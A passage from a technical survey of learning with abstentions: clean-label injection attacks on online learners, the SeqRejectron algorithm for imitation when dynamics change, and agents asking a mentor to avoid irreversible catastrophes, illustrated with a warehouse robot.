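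A learner that accepts a few mistakes can do much better. In the supplier problem, a single mistake identifies the bad supplier. The general algorithms extend this idea. They make a prediction only when a mistake would provide a lot of information, and otherwise abstain.

### A learner that knows the clean distribution

Suppose the learner knows the clean distribution but not the true rule. For a version space $V$, let $\rho_k(V)$ be the probability that $V$ can label $k$ random clean inputs in every possible way. For $k=1$, this is the share of clean inputs in the disagreement region. $\rho_k(V)$ is zero for any $k$ above the VC dimension $d$.

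Goel and colleagues' learner starts with $k=d$. For each input, it computes what $\rho_k$ would be after each of the two possible labels. It abstains if both labels would leave at least 60 percent of the current value, and otherwise predicts the label that would leave more. A mistake therefore removes more than 40 percent of $\rho_k$. Once $\rho_k$ falls to $T^{-k}$, the learner moves down to $k-1$. In total, it makes on the order of $d^2\log T$ mistakes and, on average, at most $6d$ false abstentions.

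The factor $d^2$ arises because the count of mistakes starts afresh at each level. Goel and colleagues conjectured that a factor of $d$ should be enough, and Blanchard and colleagues proved it in November 2026 by combining all the levels into one quantity:

$$\Theta(V)=\sum_{k=0}^{d}\beta^k\rho_k(V).$$

Their learner abstains if both labels would leave more than three quarters of $\Theta$, and otherwise predicts the label that would leave more. $\Theta$ starts at no more than $(1+\beta)^d$ and never falls below 1, because the true rule always stays in the version space. Each mistake removes at least a quarter of it, so

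$$\text{mistakes}\ \le\ \frac{d\log(1+\beta)}{\log(4/3)}.$$

The bound on false abstentions comes from comparing the two labels of an input $x$. If $V$ can label a set of inputs in every way under either label of $x$, then it can also label that set together with $x$ in every way. The two possible values of $\Theta$ therefore add up to much more than the current value only if there are many such sets. The learner abstains only if the sum exceeds the current value by more than $\Theta/2$. For a random clean $x$, however, the average excess is at most $\Theta/\beta$, because adding $x$ to a random set of size $k$ gives a random set of size $k+1$, which has $\beta$ times as much weight in $\Theta$. A clean input thus triggers an abstention with probability at most $2/\beta$, and the expected number of false abstentions is at most $2T/\beta$.

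With $T = 1{,}000{,}000$, $d = 10$ and $\beta = T$, the learner makes at most about 480 mistakes and an expected two false abstentions. For the 2023 learner, the figures are about 1,400 and 60. Both guarantees hold however many of the million inputs the adversary injects. But the adversary can choose when the mistakes happen, so all 480 could occur within a short period.

For the lifting robot, $d=1$ and $\Theta = 1+\beta g$, where $g$ is the share of clean loads that fall in the gap. While the gap is wide, the robot guesses on loads inside it, and each wrong guess cuts $g$ by at least half. Once the gap contains fewer than one in three million clean loads, the robot abstains on everything inside it. With $\beta$ again equal to a million, it makes at most 22 mistakes and, on average, at most one false abstention. The strict rule made no mistakes and about 28 false abstentions, so it is the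 better choice if dropping a crate is worse than calling for help.

Few builders know the clean distribution exactly. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, note that estimating the necessary probabilities by simple sampling would take $T^{O(d)}$ samples. With $d = 10$ and $T$ equal to a million rounds, $T^{10}$ is $10^{60}$. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* offers a learner that needs far fewer clean samples, but the constants are large. For the same $d$ and $T$, with the precision parameter set to 1 percent, its theorem requires about 3.3 billion clean samples. It then allows about 2,300 mistakes, plus false abstentions in 18 percent of rounds.

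### Why hiding the distribution is expensive

A robot that doesn't know the clean distribution might estimate its uncertainty by leaving out each past load in turn and counting how often the others fail to determine the missing label. An adversary can spoil this estimate by sending the same 40-kilogram crate a thousand times. When the robot leaves out one copy, the others still show that 40 kilograms is safe. The estimate therefore falls toward zero, even though the range of weights the robot can't label is as wide as before.

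Edelman and Goel proved in February 2026 that no algorithm can fully avoid this problem. For one class of VC dimension 1, every learner's mistakes and false abstentions add up to at least the order of $\sqrt{T}$. The inputs are the nodes of a tree, and each hypothesis marks as positive only the nodes on one path down from the root. Two nodes on different branches can't both be positive, and a node can't be positive if a node above it is negative. The class therefore can't label any two nodes in all four possible ways, which is why its VC dimension is only 1.

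The adversary picks a random path and divides a stream of a million rounds into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds. The inputs in each block are random draws from 1,000 children of one node on the path, and exactly one of these children is positive. The next block uses children of that positive node. One block, chosen at random, contains the clean inputs, and the adversary injects the inputs in all the others.

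The learner can't tell which block is clean. Suppose it sees a new child before the positive one has appeared. Predicting "negative" is wrong with probability at least 1 in 1,000, and predicting "positive" is at least as risky as long as two or more children could still be the positive one. If the learner abstains, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the block is clean and the abstention counts against it. Every option therefore adds at least 0.001, on average, to the total of mistakes and counted abstentions. A block contains about 632 different children, but some appear after the positive one and are easy to label. Edelman and Goel's proof gives an average total of about 0.2 per block, or 200 over the million rounds.

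A learner that knew the clean distribution could tell which block was clean. It could abstain without penalty in the other 999 blocks and answer "negative" in the clean block until the positive child appeared, making at most one mistake.

### The best tradeoff without knowing the distribution

Before 2026, algorithms for unknown distributions covered only classes of VC dimension 1 and axis-aligned boxes, with totals of roughly $\sqrt{T}$. Edelman and Goel added linear separators in the plane, with a total of about $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier work had shown that a learner that can't abstain can't learn these separators reliably if an attacker adds correctly labeled examples. But such an attacker may need many examples to spoil a single prediction. In a stream, the learner can get those examples right or abstain on them, so together they cause only one mistake.

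*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* gave the first bound that holds for every class with a finite VC dimension $d$. Its algorithm runs a separate learner for every set of rounds up to a certain size, and each learner treats the inputs from its set as clean samples. One of these sets really is clean, and a voting scheme does nearly as well as the learner that uses it. If the adversary fixes its inputs in advance, the algorithm makes on the order of $T^{3\alpha}$ mistakes and $d^2T^{1-\alpha}$ false abstentions over $T$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, for any $\alpha$ up to $1/3$. At $\alpha = 1/4$, both grow like $T^{3/4}$, which is about 32,000 for a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt{T}$.

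Blanchard and colleagues closed this gap with a learner that doesn't estimate probabilities. It looks for sets of past inputs that the hypothesis class could label in every possible way while still fitting the labels of all the other inputs. Each set of size $k$ has a weight of $\beta^k$, and the learner applies the three-quarters rule to the sum of the weights. Adding a thousand copies of one crate can't lower this sum, because the learner never divides it by the number of inputs.

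Each new input multiplies the sum by at most $1+\beta$, and each mistake removes at least a quarter of it. For small $\beta$, the share of rounds with mistakes is therefore at most roughly proportional to $\beta$. To bound false abstentions, Blanchard and colleagues imagine each past input arriving last. The learner would abstain on at most about $2d/\beta$ of them. Clean inputs are equally likely to arrive in any order, so it abstains on the $i$-th one with probability at most about $2d/(\beta i)$. Adding these up gives a total of about $(d/\beta)\log T$, and a refinement that gives older inputs more weight removes the logarithm. For any fixed $\alpha$ from 0 up to, but not including, 1, the learner can achieve

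$$\text{mistakes}=O(T^{\alpha}),\qquad E[\text{false abstentions}]=O(d\,T^{1-\alpha}).$$

They also run several copies of the tree construction side by side to show that no algorithm can improve on these rates for every class.

If the builders want about as many mistakes as false abstentions, each number is on the order of $\sqrt{dT}$, or 3,200 in the running example. The constants make the guarantee much weaker. For the simpler version, without extra weight for older inputs, the proof allows about 11,000 mistakes and 39,000 false abstentions, compared with 480 mistakes and two false abstentions for a known distribution. Computing the weights also typically takes time exponential in $d$.

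A builder who worries mainly about mistakes would choose a small $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0$, the bound on mistakes no longer grows with $T$, but the bound on false abstentions is on the order of $dT$. With $d=10$ and a million rounds, that bound is around ten million, which is more than the number of rounds, so a robot that always abstains satisfies it.

For some classes, no better guarantee is possible. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* describes a class of VC dimension 1 for which any learner that keeps its expected number of mistakes below 1/32 must, against some adversary, make at least $T/2$ false abstentions on average. Thresholds also have VC dimension 1, but a learner can make zero mistakes on them with about 28 false abstentions. A builder therefore can't determine from the VC dimension alone how much coverage a nearly error-free robot has to give up.

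### Adversaries that watch the learner

The tradeoff above assumes an oblivious adversary, which decides before the stream starts which rounds to corrupt and what to inject. An adaptive adversary chooses each injection after seeing the earlier clean inputs and the learner's answers. If the learner is given the clean distribution, it has the same guarantee against both. Otherwise, the argument about reordering clean inputs fails, because an adaptive adversary would have chosen different injections if the order had been different.

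Blanchard and colleagues prove nearly the same rates against adaptive adversaries for classes with a finite reduction dimension, a condition that limits how many version spaces a small number of labels can produce. Linear separators in $p$ dimensions satisfy it, but the bounds for them contain extra factors on the order of $p^5\log^5 T$. In the plane, with a million rounds, these factors come to about 16 million before constants, so the bound is trivial. It is still unknown whether some algorithm can handle adaptive adversaries for every class with a finite VC dimension.

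Agents face a similar difficulty even when nobody attacks them, because their own actions affect later inputs. Counting those inputs as injected preserves the bound on mistakes, which holds for any sequence of inputs whose labels follow a rule in the class. But the bound on abstentions covers only inputs that don't depend on the agent's actions. A robot whose route determines nearly everything it sees could therefore abstain almost all the time without violating the theorem.

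### Hidden and noisy labels

A robot that declines to lift a crate doesn't find out whether it could have lifted it. If the robot knows the clean distribution, its guarantees don't change, because it can wait until it makes a mistake to update its version space. If it doesn't know the distribution and stores only labeled inputs, its own decisions determine which inputs are in its history, and the reordering argument fails again. Blanchard and colleagues instead have the learner store every input without its label, use labels only after mistakes, and reset the version space at regular intervals. Against an oblivious adversary, this keeps the same rate of mistakes but adds on the order of $d\log^3 T$ false abstentions, or roughly 30,000 in the running example, ignoring constant factors.

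Even this version assumes that the learner sees the label after every prediction, which isn't true of a robot that predicts "unsafe" and leaves the crate alone.

Noise causes a different problem, because a single label can no longer rule out a hypothesis. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, studies thresholds with a known clean distribution when each label is wrong with a fixed probability $\eta$ below $1/2$. The learner abstains throughout the gap until

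$$M=\frac{16\log T}{(1-2\eta)^2}$$

loads have landed in its middle third, measured by clean probability. It then discards every threshold that fits these loads much worse than the best one does. With high probability, this removes at least a third of the gap. If loads anywhere in the gap counted toward $M$, an adversary could send them all to one edge, where they would rule out very little.

On average, this learner makes at most one more mistake than the true rule would, and its false abstentions grow like $\log^2 T$. Over a million rounds with one label in ten wrong, Heinzler's bound is about 28,000 false abstentions, compared with about 28 for the strict rule without noise. The adversary in this model can't inject inputs from regions the clean distribution never reaches, so the result doesn't cover an entirely new kind of load.

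### How an attacker can halt an agent

None of these theorems limits the total number of abstentions. If nobody tests the crates that the lifting robot declines, an attacker can send the same crate every round, and the robot will abstain each time. If the attacker's crates make up 999,000 of a million, coverage is at most 0.1 percent, even though the robot has made no mistakes and may have made no false abstentions. If someone tests each declined crate, the attacker has to vary the weight, but because weight is continuous, there is always another untested weight inside the gap.

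Abstaining on injected inputs may be acceptable for a classifier, which still answers most of the clean ones. In the processor example, a processor that abstains just waits, as it would if it never guessed. But an agent's inputs often belong to a single task. If a robot must pass 100 obstacles to deliver a crate and stops at any it can't classify, one injected obstacle prevents the delivery, even if the robot handles the other 99 well. The model doesn't penalize this failure, even if the halted robot then causes harm. It also ignores the time people spend responding to abstentions, even though an attacker can keep a mentor too busy to answer questions about clean inputs.

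Counting every abstention wouldn't help, because an adversary who always sends the load in the middle of the remaining gap could force any learner to make an average of at least 500,000 mistakes and abstentions over a million rounds. Protection against this attack has to come from outside the learner. For example, builders can restrict who can put crates in front of the robot, or give it a way around objects it can't classify.

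Operators may at least be able to detect the attack. Heinzler points out that the learner can't count its false abstentions, because nobody tells it which inputs were injected. But the theorems bound that number. If the expected number of false abstentions is at most two, the chance of 200 or more is at most 1 percent. If such a robot abstains 10,000 times, its operators can be fairly sure that thousands of those inputs were injected, unless the clean distribution has changed or the true rule was never in the hypothesis class.

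## Stopping partway through a task when the dynamics have changed

An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so a bound on errors per prediction is of little use in predicting how a whole task will go. Goel, Pei and Wang address this problem for agents that learn by imitating an expert and then work in an environment that responds differently to their actions.

### How small errors compound

Suppose the warehouse robot now delivers crates across the building by copying a driver who has steered it remotely. A delivery takes 100 steps, and the robot picks the driver's action in 99.9 percent of the states the driver visits. If a mistake at one step didn't affect later steps, the robot would average 0.1 mistakes per delivery. But one wrong turn can take it into an aisle the driver never entered, where it has no demonstration to copy. If it errs at every step from then on, the average rises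 to about five mistakes.

A policy with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ in the expert's states can make as many as $H^2\varepsilon$ mistakes over $H$ steps, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Their remedy is to have the expert label the states that the learner reaches, so the expert must stay available during training.

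Language models can compound errors too. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that inserting more mistakes into a model's record of its earlier turns lowered its accuracy at a fixed later turn. Larger models were no less affected, but accuracy stayed stable for the Qwen3 models that reason before answering.

The quadratic growth is avoidable in some settings. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyzes whole demonstrations instead of single steps. A policy that departs from the driver somewhere on more than 5 percent of deliveries has at most a $0.95^m$ chance of matching all $m$ demonstrations. With a million candidate policies, about 330 demonstrations rule out all such policies with 95 percent confidence, regardless of how many steps a delivery has.

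This result requires a limit on the total cost of a run and a policy class that doesn't grow with the length of the task. If every step can add to the cost and the policy can use a separate rule at each step, the factor $H^2$ returns. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no algorithm can avoid this factor without further assumptions, even if it queries the expert during training.

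The demonstrations also have to be free of random errors. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider an expert whose action is replaced by a random one with probability $q$ at each step. To match the same expert without these slips, a learner that has only recordings needs a number of runs that grows like $(1-q)^{-(H+2)}$, where $H$ is the number of steps per run. With 5 percent slips and 200 steps, this factor is about 30,000.

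Continuous actions, such as steering angles, are also difficult because a learner never matches them exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that for smooth, deterministic imitators the resulting error can grow exponentially with the task's length $H$, even if the dynamics quickly damp every disturbance. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) derives error growth as fast as $2^H$ and finds that committing to several actions at a time reduces this growth.

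### Two sets of recordings

All of these results concern an agent that works in the environment where it trained. In Goel, Pei and Wang's problem, the learner has $m$ recordings of an expert's states and actions in a training environment $M$, and $n$ recordings of only the same expert's states in a test environment $N$. The dynamics, meaning the probability of each next state given the current state and action, may differ between $M$ and $N$ in any way.

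For the delivery robot, the training recordings could be the driver's runs in the old building, including every steering command. The test recordings could be camera footage of the same driver's deliveries in a new building with polished floors.

From these, the learner produces a policy $\pi$ and a rule for when to abstain, which ends the run. Let $\tau$ be the step at which it abstains, or $H+1$ if it completes the task. It must rarely abstain in $M$, and in $N$ it must keep its stopped regret low. With $c_h$ as the cost of step $h$ and $\pi^*$ as the expert's policy, stopped regret is

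$$\text{Regret}_N = E_{N,\pi}\Big[\sum_{h<\tau}c_h\Big]-E_{N,\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{h<\tau}c_h\Big].$$

This compares the agent with an expert who follows the same rule for when to end the run. Total cost is at most $C_{\max}$.

Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, extends Rejectron's search for rival classifiers to whole runs. For experts who always choose the same action in the same state, it works as follows:

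1. It keeps every policy in the class that matches all the actions in the training recordings. These policies form the version space.
2. It picks any one of them as the base policy, which will control the robot.
3. It uses the test recordings to choose a small set of other surviving policies as validators.
4. In use, the robot follows the base policy until a validator would choose a different action, and then it abstains.

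Suppose the robot never exceeded one meter per second in the old building. The recordings fit both a policy that always brakes one meter before a corner and a policy that brakes there up to that speed but earlier at higher speeds. On the polished floor, the robot approaches a corner at 1.5 meters per second. If one of these policies is the base and the other is a validator, they disagree well before the corner, and the robot abstains before acting on either answer.

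Abstaining this early also solves the problem of states that no demonstration covers. The robot's runs and the driver's runs have the same distribution until the base policy first departs from the driver's choices. The driver's recordings therefore show how often a departure would go unnoticed, and the learner never needs data from the states its mistakes would lead to.

### Why a few validators are enough

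The ideal validator would be the expert's own policy, because the robot would then abstain exactly when it was about to depart from the expert. In the realizable case, the version space contains that policy, but the learner can't tell which one it is. Using every policy in the version space as a validator would guarantee that the expert's is included, but the robot might then abstain on nearly every run.

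SeqRejectron instead looks for a committee of $K$ validators that is rarely late. A committee is late on a recording, relative to a given rival policy, if the rival would have disagreed with the base policy before any committee member did. The aim is for the committee to be late relative to the expert on at most a fraction $\rho$ of the test recordings.

Suppose someone draws $K+1$ policies independently from the same distribution and makes one of them the rival and the others the committee. On any given recording, the committee is late only if the rival is strictly the earliest of the $K+1$ to disagree with the base policy. All of them are equally likely to be the earliest, so

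$$\Pr[\text{the committee is late}]\ \le\ \frac{1}{K+1}.$$

A committee of $1/\rho$ validators, rounded up, is therefore late on less than a fraction $\rho$ of the recordings on average, regardless of the size of the version space or the length of the task.

The argument applies only when the rival comes from the same distribution as the committee, but the real expert is one fixed policy. For every distribution of rivals, some way of drawing committees keeps the average below $\rho$. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a single way of drawing them therefore keeps it below $\rho$ against every rival, including the expert.

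A committee drawn this way has a probability of at most one half of being late at a rate above $2\rho$. Seven independent committees therefore have less than a 1 percent chance of all exceeding that rate. Since the robot abstains when any validator disagrees, combining the seven committees is at least as safe as using the best one alone.

The algorithm finds the right way to draw committees by playing a repeated game. In each round it draws a committee from a weighted version space, then raises the weights of policies against which that committee was late. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies, but a simple implementation must keep a weight for every policy. A faster version needs a solver for a less common problem, in which a group of states counts as positive if a policy disagrees with the base policy on at least one of them. Goel, Pei and Wang acknowledge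 that it is unclear whether such solvers are practical.

### Avoiding a penalty for long tasks

A more obvious approach would treat each step as its own PQ learning problem. If each step's learner has tolerance $\gamma$, Goel, Pei and Wang show that the agent abstains on at most a fraction $3H\gamma$ of training runs and has regret at most $2C_{\max}H\gamma$. To keep both bounds fixed as the number of steps $H$ grows, $\gamma$ must shrink in proportion to $1/H$. PQ learning needs on the order of $1/\gamma^2$ examples, so the number of demonstrations grows like $H^2$, which is a factor of 40,000 for a delivery of 200 steps.

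SeqRejectron avoids this factor by counting each run as one example, as Foster and colleagues do. If the base policy and all validators agree with the expert throughout a run, the robot completes it. If at least one of them would disagree with the expert on a fraction $a$ of training runs, the chance that none of the $m$ demonstrations reveals this is at most $e^{-am}$, however long each run is.

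The stepwise approach has a computational advantage, because it needs only a standard solver that finds the policy with the fewest errors. Whether one algorithm could have both advantages is an open question.

### How many demonstrations the theorem needs

For a class $\Pi$ of $|\Pi|$ policies, the theorem uses a tolerance $\eta = 2\rho$ and a quantity $Z$ that measures the complexity of the base policy and its validators together:

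$$Z=\Big(\big\lceil\log_2(5/\delta)\big\rceil\,\lceil 2/\eta\rceil+1\Big)\ln|\Pi|+\ln(5/\delta).$$

If the game finds an exact solution, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{abstention in } M\le\frac{Z}{m},\qquad \text{Regret}_N\le C_{\max}\left(\eta+\sqrt{\frac{2\eta Z}{n}}+\frac{3Z}{n}\right).$$

With a million policies and $\eta$ and $\delta$ both set to 0.05, there are seven committees of 40 validators. Including the base policy, the robot consults 281 policies, and $Z$ is about 3,887. Limiting abstentions to 5 percent of training runs requires about 77,700 labeled demonstrations. The bound in the paper's first version, from May 2026, had an extra factor of two and would have required about 155,000.

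When the dynamics did not change and the robot had no option to abstain, about 330 demonstrations were enough to match the driver on 95 percent of runs. Most of the difference comes from the validators, because the robot is certain to complete a run only if all 281 policies agree with the driver throughout.

Even with 77,700 test recordings as well, the regret bound is weak, at 27 percent of $C_{\max}$. A robot that wrecked its cargo on a quarter of its runs could satisfy it. Lowering the bound to 5 percent requires a smaller $\eta$, along with about 1.9 million recordings from the new building and about 220,000 labeled demonstrations.

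The theorem's independence from task length also requires that neither $C_{\max}$ nor $\ln|\Pi|$ grow with $H$. If every step can have a cost of up to 1, $C_{\max}$ equals $H$. If a policy follows a separate rule at each step, $\ln|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $H$. Using a single neural network for every step avoids the second problem, but the class of possible networks is very large. For a network with a million 16-bit weights, $\ln|\Pi|$ is about 11 million, and the same calculation then requires around 62 billion demonstrations.

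### Experts who act at random

An expert may pass a pillar on the left in some runs and on the right in others. Two policies that choose left 50 and 60 percent of the time never plainly disagree, so SeqRejectron needs a different test. At each step it measures the squared Hellinger distance between the action probabilities $p$ and $q$ of the base policy and a validator,

$$d_H^2(p,q)=1-\sum_a\sqrt{p(a)\,q(a)},$$

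which is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies with no action in common. The robot abstains when the sum over the run exceeds a threshold $\theta$. The difference between 50 and 60 percent adds about 0.005 per step, so with $\theta = 0.016$ the robot abstains at the fourth such step. Small differences that occur rarely don't trigger an abstention, while small differences that persist do.

The version space also changes, because a single action can't rule out a policy that gives that action some probability. The learner instead keeps every policy under which the recorded actions are nearly as likely as under the best-fitting policy.

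These guarantees require much more data than those for deterministic experts. With a million policies, matching the deterministic example's 5 percent abstention rate and 27 percent regret takes roughly 90 million labeled demonstrations under the bounds in the proof. The number of demonstrations grows like $1/\varepsilon^4$ when both abstention and regret must be at most $\varepsilon$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for deterministic experts.

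Goel, Pei and Wang prove that when a learner's base policy belongs to the class, the number of training examples it needs must grow at least as fast as $1/\varepsilon^3$. In their construction, each task has a single step, and in $d$ states the expert picks one of two actions with probability either $1/2+4\varepsilon$ or $1/2-4\varepsilon$. The test environment contains only these states, but they make up only about a fraction $2\varepsilon$ of the training environment, so a learner with a limit of $\varepsilon$ on abstentions must act in about half of them. Telling the two probabilities apart requires on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ visits to each state, and each state appears about once in $d/(2\varepsilon)$ training examples, so the learner needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^3$ examples.

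The proof's constant is so small that, for about a million policies and $\varepsilon$ of 5 percent, the proof rules out success only with four or fewer demonstrations. The result shows how the number of demonstrations needed grows, but not that a learner needs anything close to 90 million.

### When no policy matches the expert

An expert driver may react to sounds that the robot can't hear, so that no policy in the class fits the expert's behavior. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest number such that some policy in the class departs from the expert on at most a fraction $\Delta$ of runs in each environment. In this case, the algorithm picks the base policy that departs from the fewest training demonstrations and penalizes validators that depart from them. With unlimited data, both abstention and regret are at most on the order of $\sqrt{\Delta}$.

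The square root comes from the choice of committee size. Each of $K$ imperfect validators can cause false abstentions on a fraction $\Delta$ of training runs, for a total of about $K\Delta$, while the committee may stop too late on a fraction $1/K$ of test runs. A $K$ of about $1/\sqrt{\Delta}$ balances the two, making each about $\sqrt{\Delta}$.

With constants included, the theorem gives useful bounds only when misfit is very small. If $\Delta$ is 1 percent, it guarantees only that abstention is at most about 60 percent and regret at most nearly 60 percent of $C_{\max}$, on average over the random choice of validators. Both bounds fall below 10 percent only if the policy matches the expert at every step in all but about three runs in 10,000. One different action is enough for a run not to match, so a policy that differs from the expert on one step in 10,000 already fails this condition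 on tasks of 200 steps.

The same bounds hold when different experts made the two sets of recordings, provided a single policy in the class closely matches each expert in its own environment. Allowing different experts matters because a good driver learns to brake earlier on polished floors. One policy can describe both habits if the robot's sensors can detect the polish. Otherwise, the drivers in the two buildings respond differently to the same sensor readings, and no policy in the class will match both.

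### Tests on simulated control and games

The December 2026 version of the paper adds experiments with neural networks on a pendulum, a simulated walking robot and the Atari games Freeway and Space Invaders. In each case, the base policy learned from 30 expert episodes, far fewer than the theorem requires.

For the pendulum task, Goel, Pei and Wang trained 100 candidate networks and kept those that fit every demonstrated action, which left 8 to 80 per run. When the algorithm chose validators from all of these, it removed 99.8 percent of the regret that abstaining could remove. When it could choose from only one or three, it removed 31 to 49 percent. In Freeway, where the new environments had different traffic speeds, it removed 68 to 94 percent.

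A single well-chosen validator removed 96 percent of the avoidable regret in the pendulum task, so the hundreds of validators in the theory are needed only in the worst case. But that validator disagreed with the base policy at some point in 96 percent of test episodes, so an agent that abstained at the first disagreement would have stopped nearly all of them early. In the experiments, agents abstained only after enough disagreement had accumulated, using a threshold that made them abstain in about 2 percent of training episodes.

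Ignoring early disagreements makes the agents more useful, but the theorem for deterministic experts doesn't cover a rule that does this. The theorem for random experts didn't apply in six of the eight Space Invaders runs either, because none of the 25 validators fit the demonstrations closely enough. The results support choosing validators by their disagreement on test recordings, but they don't confirm the guarantees.

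### The expert has to go first

The dynamics may change arbitrarily, but the learner needs recordings of the expert acting in the new environment before the agent starts there. For the car that pulls over in a blizzard, someone must already have recorded the same driver, or one with similar habits, driving in blizzards. If the recordings show only rain, the validators are chosen for rain, and the theorem gives no bound on regret in snow.

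The method therefore suits cases where people already do the job and the agent is about to join them, such as a second warehouse with experienced drivers. It doesn't help an agent that is the first to enter a collapsed building, or one whose environment changes after the recordings end.

The agent may also abstain on almost every run in the new environment. Goel, Pei and Wang bound its abstention rate there by

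$$\frac{Z}{m}+d(M,N),$$

where $d(M,N)$ is the total variation distance between the expert's whole sequences of states in the two environments. This distance can be large even if each step changes little. Suppose the robot skids on one step in 100 on the polished floor, at random, and never skidded in the old building. About 87 percent of 200-step deliveries then include a skid, so the bound on abstentions is about 92 percent. The actual rate depends on whether the validators disagree after a skid, and if they all steer out of it the same way, the robot carries on.

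### Stopped and switched regret

A robot that abstains halfway up a ramp may score as well as the driver on stopped regret, even if the cart then rolls backward.

Switched regret includes these later costs. It is the expected cost of a run in which the agent acts until step $\tau$ and the expert acts from then on, minus the expected cost of a run by the expert alone. An agent that leaves the expert in an unrecoverable position has high switched regret, even if it abstained before any cost arose.

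For deterministic experts, the bound on stopped regret also holds for switched regret. Unless a departure went unnoticed, the robot abstains in a state the driver would also have reached, so the driver can finish the run as if the robot had never been in control. For example, the robot can safely hand over control halfway up a ramp that the driver was going to climb anyway, although that may be a bad place to remain stopped.

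For random experts, the known bounds differ. The number of labeled demonstrations that guarantees abstention and relative switched regret of at most $\varepsilon$ grows like

$$\frac{v}{\varepsilon^4}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^3},$$

up to logarithmic factors and the size of the class, where $v$ measures how strongly the expert's random choices affect its total cost. When $v$ is close to zero, this is better than the $1/\varepsilon^4$ for stopped regret. Goel, Pei and Wang find this unintuitive, because a limit on switched regret seems to be the stronger promise, and they leave open whether a better analysis would remove the difference.

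Switched regret also assumes that the expert chooses the action at step $\tau$, with no delay. A driver who needs three seconds to look up and find the controls takes over in a later state, which depends on what the robot did while it waited.

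## Asking a mentor when mistakes are irreversible

SeqRejectron's agent abstains once and leaves the rest of the run to the expert. An agent can instead ask a mentor for a single action, learn from the answer and carry on. This option matters most when an agent has to learn while acting and some mistakes are permanent, because it can't learn by trial and error.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent chooses between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell from what it knows which is which.

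Adding a safe action doesn't help. Suppose the warehouse robot earns half a point per step in its usual aisle. An unmarked ramp leads either to a bay where it would earn a full point per step or to a pit where it would earn nothing, and the robot can't return from either. However long it works in the aisle, its data fit both possibilities. Whether it stays in the aisle or tries the ramp, it may earn half a point less per step, forever, than it would have with the other choice.

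Most guarantees for reinforcement learning avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes. Some assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, or that someone resets it after each episode. Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms designed for such settings eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. Other guarantees, such as R-max's, compare the agent only with the best policy from its current state, so a robot stuck at the bottom of a pit has no further regret because no policy could do better from there.

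A mentor who knows the warehouse can settle the question by taking the ramp once, much as a label settles a KWIK learner's abstention.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, build the possibility of ruin into the objective. At each step $t$ the agent observes an input $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, whose policy is $\pi^m$. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of getting through all $T$ steps, so the agent's regret is

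$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

The agent never observes a payoff, because in reality we can see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers.

This objective is much stricter than the usual one, which requires only that average regret per step approach zero. A learner that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps has a low average regret, but if each mistake carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 23,000. Plaut and his co-authors therefore want both total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as $T$ grows. The builders choose $T$ in advance, and a longer run calls for stricter settings from the start, so this doesn't mean that the danger fades during a run.

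The guarantee is relative to the mentor. If the mentor has a 0.01 percent risk of catastrophe at each step, its chance of getting through 100,000 steps without one is about 1 in 22,000. An agent can match the mentor's chance without being safe in any useful sense.

### Why similar situations are not enough

To learn anything about states in which it hasn't asked, the agent needs some link between one state and another. Plaut and his co-authors assume local generalization, which means that an action the mentor took in a similar state is nearly as safe as the mentor's action in the present one. Formally, for some constant $L$ and all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

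$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))|\ \le\ L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The lifting robot's sharp threshold violates this condition. If every load up to 50 kilograms is safe and anything heavier is certain to cause a catastrophe, one extra gram can cause it. If the risk instead rises steadily from zero at 45 kilograms to certainty at 55, the condition holds with $L = 0.1$ per kilogram. Plaut and Liévano-Karim's paper gives the example of 3 and 3.1 millimeter spots on an X-ray, which usually imply similar risks of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 millimeters, a suitable description of the images would have to place the two spots far apart.

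Local generalization isn't enough by itself. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the mentor can follow any policy that satisfies local generalization, an agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps has worst-case regret approaching 1. This means that in the worst case, the agent almost certainly doesn't survive even though the mentor certainly would.

In the construction, the inputs are random points between 0 and 1, an interval divided into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe everywhere, and the other is safe at the edges but slightly risky in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, an agent that knows the right action in one section learns nothing about which is right in the next.

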